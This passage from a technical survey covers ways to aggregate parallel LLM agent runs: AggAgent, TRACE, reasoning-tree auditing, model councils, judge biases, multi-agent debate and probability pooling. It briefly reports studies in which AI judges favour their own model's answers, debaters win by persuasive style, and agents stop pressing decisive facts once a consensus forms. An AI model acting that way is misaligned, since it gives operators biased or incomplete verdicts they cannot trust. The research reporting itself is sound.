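Shortening works for a page of mathematics, but a research agent's trajectory can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, keep the trajectories whole and give the aggregator tools for looking things up in them. Their system, AggAgent, starts with the question and a few facts about each trajectory, such as its length and which tools the copy used. It then has four tools:

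1. `get_solution` returns the final answer of one copy or of all of them.
2. `search_trajectory` looks for keywords in one trajectory and returns the steps whose wording matches best.
3. `get_segment` returns a range of steps in full, including the copy's reasoning and what its tools returned.
4. `finish` submits the answer, with a reason.

With the migration reviews, AggAgent would first call `get_solution`, which would return five verdicts against three. A search for "billing" in an approving trajectory might return nothing relevant, while `get_segment` on an objecting one would show the code that reads the old column. Together, these results would show that the approving copy had missed the job rather than judged it harmless. But AggAgent can't open the repository itself, so it couldn't read the billing code if no copy had.

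Lee and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks with eight runs per question. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and BrowseComp-Plus asks similar questions about a fixed collection of documents. HLE has expert-level academic questions. DeepSearchQA questions have several right answers, and a response must give them all. HealthBench-Hard and ResearchRubrics call for long answers, on medicine and on open-ended research questions respectively. The table gives the average score over all six, with the same model running and aggregating:

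| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 30.0 | 40.1 | 44.0 |
| Vote | 32.8 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 37.6 | 46.2 | 50.6 |
| Copy with the fewest tool calls | 34.6 | 45.8 | 48.0 |
| Most confident copy | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| New answer from summaries of the trajectories | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| New answer from the final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
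| AggAgent | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

AggAgent's average score across the six benchmarks was 13 to 18 points higher than a single copy's and 2.4 to 5.3 points higher than the next-best method's. The averages are a little unfair to voting, because it doesn't work on three of the benchmarks and Lee and colleagues used the single-copy score for those.

With GLM, about two thirds of AggAgent's lead over the next-best method came from the two benchmarks with long answers, where a model did the grading. On 150 BrowseComp questions, AggAgent got only four more right with GLM than the aggregator that saw just the final answers, two more with Qwen, and one more with MiniMax. Most of the benefit on questions like these seems to come from having a model read the answers at all.

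Weighting votes by confidence was surprisingly useful here, raising the vote's accuracy for GLM on BrowseComp from 32.7% to 50.7%. This may be because a copy reports low confidence when its search finds nothing and it has to guess.

AggAgent added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with 3.7% for reading just the final answers. Summarising every trajectory beforehand added 41% and usually gave worse long answers, because the summaries left out detail.

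### Choosing a trajectory instead of writing an answer

If one copy already has the right answer, writing a new answer adds work and another chance to make a mistake. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) therefore trains a small selector that scores the finished trajectories and returns an existing answer.

TRACE splits each trajectory into its searches and the passages they returned. It links passages in different trajectories when they have the same text or come from the same document. A neural network passes information along these links, so its record of a passage can reflect other copies' searches that led to the same source. TRACE then scores each answer against the searches and passages in its own trajectory. The score also depends on how many copies gave the answer. Zhou and colleagues trained the network on answers marked right or wrong, without changing the search agent.

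They compared TRACE with three aggregators, including AggAgent, on 3,125 short questions with sixteen runs each. The copies ran on Qwen2.5-14B and the aggregators on Qwen3-32B. TRACE answered 45.2% of the questions correctly, and the best aggregator answered 43.9%. With a fine-tuned version of the search model, the figures were 49.2% and 48.0%. On three benchmarks with longer searches, TRACE averaged 78.6%, 3.1 points higher than voting. It also processed questions at least ten times as fast as the aggregators.

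A lead of 1.3 points amounts to about 40 questions, and the scoring may explain some of it. An answer counted as right only if it matched the answer key exactly after normalisation, which favours a method that returns answers unchanged over one that rewords them. Lee and colleagues used model graders, which can accept different wording. The tasks also differ, since TRACE's tests have short answers that one copy can find alone, while AggAgent did especially well on long answers to which several copies could contribute.

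The saving in runs may matter more than the lead over aggregators. On one set of trajectories, TRACE with eight runs came within 0.4 points of a vote among 64. Training such a selector requires answers already marked right or wrong, though, and few operators have hundreds of database migrations with known outcomes. Treating shared sources as support is also risky, because the copies may all have reached the same outdated page by running similar searches.

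### Auditing the points where reasoning diverges

Long trajectories often agree for most of their length. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the judge look only at the points where the trajectories diverge.

The AgentAuditor system cuts each copy's reasoning into short steps and adds them one by one to a tree. If a step is close enough in meaning to an existing one, the two share a node. Otherwise, the new step starts a branch. At each fork, the auditor receives the shared steps leading to it and the next few steps along each branch. It checks the facts, arithmetic, logic, conditions of the problem and any unstated assumptions, then picks a branch. The system can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

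The migration reviews might share the steps "read the script" and "find what uses the old column". One branch then searches only the shop's web application, while the other also searches the scheduled jobs. Comparing those two steps is much easier than comparing eight full reviews, and it shows why the verdicts differ.

Yang and colleagues added AgentAuditor to four existing multi-agent systems built on small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks:

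| Multi-agent system | Vote | Ordinary judge | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 56.3% | 55.9% | 59.9% |
| DyLan | 56.0% | 55.5% | 59.4% |
| GPTSwarm | 56.7% | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| AgentPrune | 56.1% | 56.2% | 58.8% |

An ordinary judge did worse than a vote in three of the four systems, so reading the candidates isn't enough. AgentAuditor gained about three points over voting. In cases where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, where a vote is always wrong, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a harder mathematics test. The AMC figure matches nine out of eleven, so it may rest on very few problems.

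The tree explains only part of the improvement, because Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on examples where the popular branch was sometimes wrong. Grouping steps by similarity can also put "the job reads the column" and "the job no longer reads the column" in one node, which hides the disagreement the auditor was supposed to examine.

### Joining finds and blending claims

Suppose one copy finds that the nightly billing job reads the old column, and another finds that an annual tax report does. An aggregator should list both, because both can be true. DeepSearchQA rewards such combined lists. With GLM, AggAgent scored 49.3% on it, compared with 35.3% for taking the most confident copy's list.

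Suppose one copy concludes that the customer table will lock for four minutes and another concludes that it will lock for less than a second. An aggregator might write that customers "may notice a brief interruption", which sounds balanced but has no evidence behind it. Before combining two claims, the aggregator has to check whether they could both be true. It can keep both if they could, but if they conflict, as here, it has to choose one or report that the question is open.

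Claims that look incompatible may only differ in scope. An estimate of four minutes might be right for the full table, and one of under a second for a sample. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) included a check for such differences in their instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered 100 research questions separately. An analyst model then sorted their claims, noting agreements, conflicts, calculations and what each estimate referred to. A writer saw only the question and the analyst's notes, so anyone can check the notes later to see whether the analyst or the writer dropped a detail.

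Details that only one answer contains are the easiest to lose. Wu and colleagues checked the rubric points that exactly one of the three answers had covered. Their council kept 51.1% of these, and an aggregator that wrote straight from the three answers kept 43.7%. In the migration, a lone objection about the annual tax report would be such a detail.

The council scored 1.9 points higher overall than direct writing. But on the 68 tasks where the recorded model versions matched, direct writing scored 1.7 points higher, so it is unclear whether the analyst's notes improve the final answer. The council also scored only 0.5 points above Claude Opus 5 alone, a difference well within chance. The council used three different models, and copies of one model would probably have fewer separate details to combine.

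### How judges go wrong

Developers already let models judge large numbers of findings. Anthropic had 45 agents search fifteen open-source projects for security flaws and review one another's reports on a shared forum. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities. The experiment compared the group with agents working alone but didn't isolate the arbiter's accuracy, so its results don't show how many real flaws an arbiter would reject or how many false ones it would accept.

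A judge may favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. The engineer can measure this by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge picks the same candidate both times for 80 pairs out of 100, and for the other 20 picks whichever came first. Shuffling the candidates would make those 20 decisions random. That is fairer than always listing the same copy first, but the decisions would still be worthless, and the engineer can identify them only by running both orders. Wu and colleagues always listed GPT, Gemini and Claude in that order, so a preference for one position in their study would look like a preference for one model.

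Length can also sway a judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found a bias related to response length in three of the four judge models it examined, all but Skywork, so operators need to check the judge they use. Wang and colleagues produced 256 attempts at each problem and tried different ways of choosing which ones the HeavySkill reader would see, and choosing the longest worked worst. The eight migration reviews should therefore have the same format and roughly the same length before a judge reads them.

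Deference to the majority is harder to remove because the majority is usually informative. In the same experiment, showing the reader the attempts with the most common answer worked best. But a judge that only follows the majority adds nothing to a vote. Wang and colleagues also ran a small model on a large set of problems, with sixteen attempts at each, and looked at the problems where fewer than half the attempts were right. Deliberation fixed more than 500 of these, roughly a quarter, and left about 1,400 unresolved. Where most attempts were right, it made the outcome worse on only about 30 problems. Some of the 1,400 were probably too hard for the model, so the figures don't measure deference alone.

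Judges also prefer their own model's work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, each judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Every judge did this, including those whose answers were among the weakest. Neither the quality of the answers, their position, nor knowledge of which model had written them explained the preference.

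*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) suggests that style is part of the reason models prefer their own output. Ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so the choices had no writing style. When the judges didn't know who had chosen each set, they showed no preference for their own. Labelling a set "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Removing names should therefore help, but a judge may still favour prose that reads like its own.

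The problem could matter most when a person disagrees with the model, because the person may well be right. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. If the shop's database administrator adds a ninth review that contradicts the other eight, a model judge may underrate it. A related model might not be a neutral judge either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models built on Qwen favoured one another's image captions in nine of twelve pairings.

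### When the judge is another copy

If copies of one model wrote all eight reviews, a judge running the same model has no obvious reason to favour one author over another. The greater risk is that the judge will accept mistakes the reviews share.

A judge that merely solves the problem again is just one more voter with the power to overrule the others. In the hypothetical set of yes-or-no questions where the model had a misconception about 30%, a five-to-three majority was right 59% of the time. Among questions that produce such a split, 54.8% are easier ones, on which a copy is right with probability 0.8, and 45.2% are misconceptions, on which it is right with probability 0.3. A judge that ignored the reviews and answered for itself would be right with probability

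0.548 × 0.8 + 0.452 × 0.3 ≈ 57%

which is slightly worse than taking the majority. To be worth running, the judge has to learn something from the reviews that a ninth reviewer wouldn't know.

A judge from the same model as the copies can often decide between their conclusions, because its context is different even though its weights are the same. For example, if two of eight copies found the relevant billing code and the other six ran checks, the judge sees both the code and the checks. Such a judge may be adequate when the copies disagree because they read different files. But if all the copies misunderstand how the database locks its tables, the judge probably misunderstands it too, and will approve a well-written review that makes the mistake.

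A different model could help with those shared mistakes, even if it isn't good at solving the original problem. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to read a smaller reasoning model's attempts at competition mathematics. Qwen alone had scored only 12.8% on one of the tests, but the answers it gave after reading the attempts were more accurate than the smaller model's single attempts. Lee and colleagues used the stronger MiniMax instead of GLM to aggregate GLM's runs. Scores generally rose, and on BrowseComp-Plus the result exceeded GLM's pass@8. That may reflect MiniMax's greater ability more than its independence from GLM, but the operator benefits either way. Since the judge runs once and the reviewers run eight times, it makes sense to spend more on the judge.

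If only one model is available, the judge should at least be a fresh copy. An agent that has already reviewed the migration has its conclusion in its context, marked as its own, and the experiment with "self" and "other" labels suggests that the mark alone can affect its judgment.

### A protocol for the judge

The following procedure combines precautions from these studies. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so the engineer should first try it on past disagreements whose outcomes are known.

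1. Remove names, roles, stated confidence and vote counts from the reviews. Merge reviews that make the same claims for the same reasons, put the rest into one format and shuffle them.
2. Give them to a fresh copy, or preferably to a different model, with access to the trajectories.
3. Before asking for a verdict, ask for a list of the claims that can't all be true. Ask separately for claims that appear in only one review, so that a lone finding doesn't get lost.
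4. Have the judge rule on each conflict and cite the evidence, such as a line of code, a log entry or a tool result. "Not settled" must be an acceptable ruling.
5. Open every citation to check that the evidence exists and supports the ruling. A program can do the first part.
6. Repeat the rulings with the reviews in reverse order, and mark any that change as not settled.
7. Write the final answer from the rulings, including the open ones.

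Hiding the vote counts from the judge discards useful information, since the majority is usually right. The engineer can check the counts after the judge has ruled, when they can no longer influence how it reads the evidence. If the judge sided with one copy against seven, its citation is worth rechecking.

For the migration, the rulings might look like this:

| Conflict | Evidence in the trajectories | Ruling |
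|---|---|---|
| Does the billing job read the old column? | The line of code that reads it, and a schedule showing that the job still runs every night | Yes |
| Will the customer table lock for several minutes? | One copy's prediction, with no measurement | Not settled; time it on a duplicate |
| Would several minutes of downtime be acceptable? | No rule in the shop's documents | Not settled; ask the person responsible |

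The first ruling is enough to stop the script from running tonight, whatever the answers to the other two.

AI judges are less reliable when nothing in the trajectories could settle the conflict, as with the quality of a design. The Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on freelance projects, still uses people to compare each result with a professional's work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The index's researchers tried using AI judges instead, but The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that they still can't replace the human evaluators.

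## Letting the copies argue

The engineer could give each copy the other seven migration reviews and ask it to answer again, instead of sending all eight to a judge. Researchers call this debate. A copy that approved the migration might change its verdict after reading about the billing job, or point out that the shop is retiring the job next week. Debate usually takes several times as much compute as a vote, and it has often been no more accurate.

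### Two kinds of debate

In cooperative debate, the copies try to find the right answer together:

1. Each copy answers alone.
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning, then answers again.
3. The copies repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, or until they all agree.
4. The system takes the most common final answer.

In adversarial debate, the copies defend rival answers and somebody else decides:

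1. The system assigns each debater an answer to defend, whatever it thought before.
2. The debaters present evidence and attack each other's arguments.
3. A judge that took no part reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced adversarial debate in 2018. Qian (2026) explains in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that its purpose is oversight, since competing arguments may help a judge assess answers it could not produce or verify alone. Debate has since spread to routine checking. *ART* (2026), for example, verifies claims with a supporter, an attacker and a judge.

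In a cooperative debate about the migration, all eight copies would revise their verdicts. In an adversarial debate, one copy would argue for shipping and another against, and the engineer would decide.

### Why ideal reasoners would agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree. His theorem concerns two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update them correctly on the evidence each sees. Suppose their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Then these probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence.

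Two copies can reach agreement by exchanging their probabilities. Suppose both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the migration will break billing. One finds code that reads the old column, which it was four times as likely to find if billing will break, so its probability rises to 80%. The other finds a note about retiring the job, which it was twice as likely to find if billing will be fine, so its probability falls to 33%. If the two findings are independent given the truth, each copy can infer the strength of the other's evidence from the announced probability alone. The combined odds that billing will break are 4 × ½ = 2 to 1, so both copies should move to 67%.

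Now suppose both copies had found the same line of code. Each would announce 80%, and neither should change its estimate, because neither has told the other anything new. A copy that mistook the other's 80% for independent evidence would multiply 4 by 4 and raise its estimate to 94%. Copies of one model often read the same files, so a debate can easily make them more confident than their evidence justifies.

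Copies with the same weights and instructions start with nearly the same prior, but they may not update correctly. When two copies also have identical contexts, neither has private evidence to share, and their disagreement comes from random sampling. Reading another copy's reasoning may still reveal a mistake, but knowing only that it chose differently adds little beyond what a vote count shows.

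Aumann's reasoners also learn from each other's announcements, which requires the announcements to reflect what the speakers think. Qian found that a model's stated agreement can depend mostly on the tone it is told to take. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions. When told to seek common ground, members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the committee, compared with 10% to 19% when told to stress-test the other side's position. Yet members ended with the option they had first chosen in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no right answer, so keeping the same option isn't necessarily a mistake. But an engineer reading a transcript can't assume that "I strongly agree" means a copy has changed its mind, or that a hostile reply reflects a real objection.

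The theorem also guarantees agreement but not truth. A mistaken idea in the shared weights is part of the common prior, so two copies could exchange everything they know and still agree on the mistake.

### Debate compared with a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of having several copies from the benefit of letting them talk. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and the prediction of which response people prefer. The researchers took a vote on the first answers, then let the copies debate and took another vote at the end. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks:

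| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, each copy reading only some of the others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, with a central agent combining the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had a higher average score than debate in every comparison, and longer debates among all five copies did worse than shorter ones. With Qwen, the group scored lower than a single copy after three rounds. Two rounds of debate also require fifteen answers per question, compared with five for a vote.

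The averages make debate look worse than it was on most subjects, though. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% by vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. Without that benchmark, the vote averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. The vote also won on school mathematics, while debate tied or won by less than three points on each of the other five benchmarks. With Llama, however, debate lost on five of the seven.

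In smaller checks, the conclusion mostly held for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 94.3% on school mathematics by vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. Giving the copies different professional roles helped on medical questions, where debate scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for the vote. On school mathematics, the same approach scored 80.3%, far below the vote's 93.7%.

### The martingale argument

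To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model debate as if the copies counted answers and ignored arguments. Each copy holds a number for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives a particular answer is that answer's number divided by the total. After each round, the copy adds one to an answer's number for every copy that gave that answer.

Suppose every copy starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. Five copies answer, and every copy sees all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. If four are right, the weights become 7 and 3, and each copy's chance of being right next time rises to 70%. If only one is right, the weights become 4 and 6, and the chance falls to 40%. On average three of the five are right, which gives 6 and 4, or 60% again.

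The same cancellation happens with any starting numbers. If the right answer has *a* out of a total of *A*, and a copy sees *n* answers, its expected chance of being right in the next round is

(a + n × a/A) / (A + n) = a/A

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In this model, a debate may move the copies towards the truth or away from it, but on average they stay where they were.

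That result concerns a single copy's chance of being right, but the final vote can become slightly less accurate. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, each copy is still right 60% of the time on average, but a vote on the new answers is right only 66.7% of the time, because all five copies have updated on the same lucky or unlucky set of answers and become more alike.

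The proof assumes that each copy's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the copies it hears from. It also assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, which is more doubtful, since a copy may notice a mistake in an argument. Counting answers without favoring right or wrong ones doesn't easily explain the arithmetic results either. After three rounds of debate, Qwen's final vote was right on only 67% of the problems, while a single copy averaged 81%, so the discussion probably turned some right answers into wrong ones.

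Choi and colleagues then tried to make debate favor right answers. In a version that needs the answer key, any copy that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate, and Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%. Two practical versions used the previous round's majority answer instead of the answer key. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the majority, and in the other, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but the best average, 76.3%, was still slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

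### When arguments carry information

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, a copy considers how likely each of the other responses would be under every possible interpretation of the problem, instead of just counting them. A response that makes sense only under the right interpretation can therefore outweigh several that would make sense under any interpretation.

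Suppose four reviewers write "the script looks fine", and each of these reviews is 1.2 times as likely to appear if the migration is safe as if it is unsafe. A fifth reviewer quotes the line of billing code that reads the old column, and that review is ten times as likely to appear if the migration is unsafe as if it is safe. Together, the first four reviews favour safety by 1.2⁴, or about 2.1 to 1. If safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, the combined odds are 10 to 2.1 that the migration is unsafe, a probability of 83%, even though four of the five reviewers judged it safe.

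Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats the initial vote if at least one copy starts from the right interpretation and several other conditions hold. One condition is that responses are independent once the interpretation is known. The researchers acknowledge that this may fail if agents imitate one another or share strong biases, and copies of one model may well do both.

Their experiments compared debates among seven copies, lasting up to ten rounds, with a vote among seven. Debate scored higher in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, lower in six and the same in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, scored 0.8 to 4.1 points higher with debate on all six of its tests. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost eight points lower on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks. On a test of judging answers, the groups soon moved towards unanimity, with all seven copies right or all seven wrong.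 Many of the gains were within the margin of error, and the debates used far more computing than the votes.

The two theorems are compatible. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that they describe different situations. Debate is neutral if copies only react to one another's answers, but it can correct mistakes if some responses contain evidence that the others can recognise as good. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training models for the second situation, so that each copy's private critique of the discussion tends to favour the truth.

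Whether a debate actually helps depends on how many right answers it rescues and how many it spoils. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, write the gain over a vote as

gain = (H × R) + (M × I) − (V × L)

*H* is the share of questions that the vote got wrong even though at least one copy was right (the selection gap for a vote), and *R* is the share of those that debate corrects. *M* is the share that no copy got right, and *I* is the share of those that debate solves. *V* is the share that the vote got right, and *L* is the share of those that debate makes wrong.

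Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the vote is right on 700, only a minority of copies is right on 150, and no copy is right on the other 150. If debate corrects the answer in 40% of the cases where a minority was right, it gains 60 questions, and if it does so in 4% of the cases where no copy was right, it gains another 6. If it also changes 5% of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, it loses 35, for a net gain of 31. If it changes 10%, it loses 70 and does worse than the vote. Because the vote is usually right, even a small tendency to abandon right answers can cancel the gains from correcting a large share of the wrong ones.

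### Newer designs at equal cost

Comparing a debate with a vote is fair only if both use about the same amount of computing. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-4B produce twenty answers per question, either as twenty votes or as five rounds of debate among four copies. They scored the debates by a vote at round 3. Over eight subjects, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6%. Most of that lead comes from a 60-question subject on moral judgments, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven subjects, the lead averages 0.8 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, debate showed little gain over a vote, roughly as the martingale argument implies.

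Other researchers have changed who debates, what the copies hear or how much weight they give it:

| Design | Model and test | Vote | New design | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only when uncertain, then vote (Yoa and colleagues) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, competition mathematics | 86.4% | 88.0% | About equal |
| Varied first answers and trained confidence | Qwen2.5-7B, science questions | 33.5% | 36.1% | More for the new design |
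| Pass on only the messages that disagree | Llama 3.1 8B, six tests | 68.5% | 71.1% | Not matched |

In the system by Yoa and colleagues, one copy, the leader, answers first. If its confidence in every token of the answer is high enough, the system stops. Otherwise the system asks another copy to attack the answer, lets the leader revise it, and brings in further help if the leader's confidence is still too low. This scored 87.2% on 500 competition problems with about a fifth of the tokens of a seven-way vote. Taking a vote over five runs of the system used about as many tokens as the seven-way vote and scored 88.0%, solving about eight more problems than the seven-way vote did.

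Confidence was a poor guide for weighting votes, but here the system only needs it to pick out the difficult questions. Even so, in tests by Yoa and colleagues, the answers with the highest confidence were wrong 14.5% of the time. The system never debates those answers, so it would not catch a misconception that every copy holds confidently.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw ten answers and start the debate with the five that differ most. They also train the model to report its confidence accurately and to take other copies' confidence into account. With both changes, two small models beat a five-way vote on all eight test sets. But the method uses about thirty answers per question as well as the training, so some of the improvement may come from the additional computing.

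*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting what the copies read. Between rounds, a filtering agent picks the messages that differ most from one another and from the majority, and the system passes these on word for word. If two copies answer A and one answers B, the copies that chose A then read the argument for B without also reading A repeated. Averaged over six tests, this beat voting by 1.1 to 5.9 points with four small models. The idea is also easy to borrow, because eight reviews with three distinct positions can be reduced to three messages.

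### Conformity

Debate would be most useful when one copy knows something the others don't. Anthropic tested this with a hidden profile, a task from research on human groups in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and the facts known to only one member favour the right one. In a migration, all four copies might know that the script passed its tests, ran quickly on a sample and has a backup. One might also know about the billing job, and another about the tax report.

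Groups of four agents discussed choices of this kind, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted between two options. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of the 400 episodes each model played, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option and the agents kept returning to them. Agents with the decisive facts either never mentioned them or stopped pressing them once a consensus had formed. Claude Mythos 5 was the exception. Its groups were right about 85% of the time, so stronger models can do much better, but discussion was still less reliable than putting all the facts in one context.

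Simply telling copies to trust a dissenter could make them worse at other tasks. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent that believes every dissenter would do well on the hidden-profile task but badly on this one, so agents need to check what a dissenter reports.

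Copies can also fail to agree at all. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents on a simple game. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another, and none was trying to disrupt the game. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Most failed groups ran out of rounds rather than agreeing on an invalid number.

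The agents ran on one of two small models, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Groups succeeded in 67.4% of runs with the 14B model and 15.8% with the 8B model. With the 14B model, they succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents, but in 59.1% when it said some might be present.

A short program could have solved this game by taking the lowest starting number. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) applies a more sophisticated version of that idea. It adds filters to the agents, drawn from the older theory of distributed computing, that limit the influence of outlying values. When every agent could communicate with every other, the filters restored agreement where prompting alone had failed. If the copies only need to agree on the same harmless option, such as a file name, the operator should use a fixed rule and save discussion for questions where reasons matter.

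### Arguing before a judge

The evidence for adversarial debate is strongest when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Qian reports that in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat asking the judge directly on reading tasks where only the debaters had the source article. Results were mixed on tasks without such an advantage, and extra turns of debate brought no significant benefit.

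*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested the less favourable case with a newer model. Three copies of GPT-5.5, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, read the same claim and the same evidence. They debated for two rounds over whether the evidence supported the claim, and a fixed rule combined their verdicts. The panel helped in some cases but not in others. The paper notes that discussion can't reveal a source that no agent received.

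For copies of one model, assigning sides has an advantage over free discussion. A copy told to attack the migration will look for problems that a neutral reviewer might never consider, and it can't give in to the majority. However, the copy assigned the wrong side will also write a plausible case. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) warns that debaters may then win through style instead of truth, and recommends judges that reward verifiable reasoning and penalise unsupported claims.

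An engineer with ten minutes to spare is like the judge without the article. The copies have read the whole repository, and a debate could direct the engineer to the few lines of code that matter. A model judge would gain less if it could read the repository itself.

### When to open a debate and how to protect a minority

Many disagreements don't need a debate. If a test can settle the question, running it is better than arguing. If the copies have the same evidence and differ only through random sampling, a vote takes less compute and is usually about as good. If they have different evidence, the hidden-profile results support collecting all the facts in one context and having a single aggregator decide. If the copies all agree, a debate requires assigning one of them to object.

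Debate makes most sense for the remaining cases, which are disagreements about how to interpret the evidence, where one copy can check another's reasoning, and investigations too long for one context, where only the copy that did the work can answer questions about it. Even then, the operator should first test debate on past cases and count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it replaces with wrong ones.

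The experiments suggest several precautions for a right minority, although nobody has tested this particular combination:

1. Save every copy's first answer and take a vote before the copies see one another's work.
2. Have each copy list the facts it found and where it found them, before anyone discusses a verdict.
3. Circulate each distinct position once, with its evidence and without the number of supporters.
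4. Ask any copy that changes its verdict to name the fact or the error that changed it.
5. Stop after one or two rounds and compare the result with the first vote.
6. Keep an objection open until somebody refutes it with evidence, even if the copy that raised it has given way.

The fourth precaution also protects a correct majority, because a copy that can't give a reason for switching should keep its first answer. The engineer should still check any stated reason that decides the outcome.

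In the migration debate, the copies would read three positions: the case for shipping, the billing objection and the prediction about table locks. The billing objection would include the line of code and the nightly schedule. An approving copy could refute it by finding a commit that retires the job before the migration runs. If no copy can refute it, the objection stands, even if both copies that raised it have since agreed with the other six.

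## Combining estimates and linked judgments

Votes, tests and judges mostly settle a conflict by picking one candidate, which works poorly for numerical estimates. If three copies put the chance that the migration will lock the customer table for more than a minute at 60%, 70% and 95%, a figure that combines all three will usually be more accurate than one picked at random. Picking also works poorly when judgments depend on one another, because the winning answer to one question may contradict the winning answers to the others.

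### Shared and independent evidence

Suppose instead that all three copies say 70%. If they read the same files, the combined estimate should stay at about 70%, just as the two debaters who had found the same line of code had no reason to change their estimates. If each copy found independent evidence, strong enough by itself to move an undecided reader to 70%, the combined estimate should rise to about 93%. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so starting from even odds, three such findings multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1.

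One formula covers both cases. With *n* copies giving probabilities *p*ᵢ, the combined probability *P* satisfies

log(P / (1 − P)) = (d/n) Σ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Setting *d* to 1 averages the log odds, which suits copies with the same evidence. Setting it to *n* multiplies the odds, which suits fully independent evidence. Copies that read partly different files belong somewhere in between. The common rules give quite different answers for the estimates of 60%, 70% and 95%:

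| Rule | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Median | 70% |
| Mean | 75% |
| Mean of the log odds | 80% |
| Multiplied odds | 98.5% |

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that earlier forecasting ensembles tried several such rules, including the median and the geometric mean. Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts more influence. If the third copy's forecast had been 99.9% instead of 95%, the mean would rise by less than two percentage points, but the probability obtained by averaging log odds would rise by 14.

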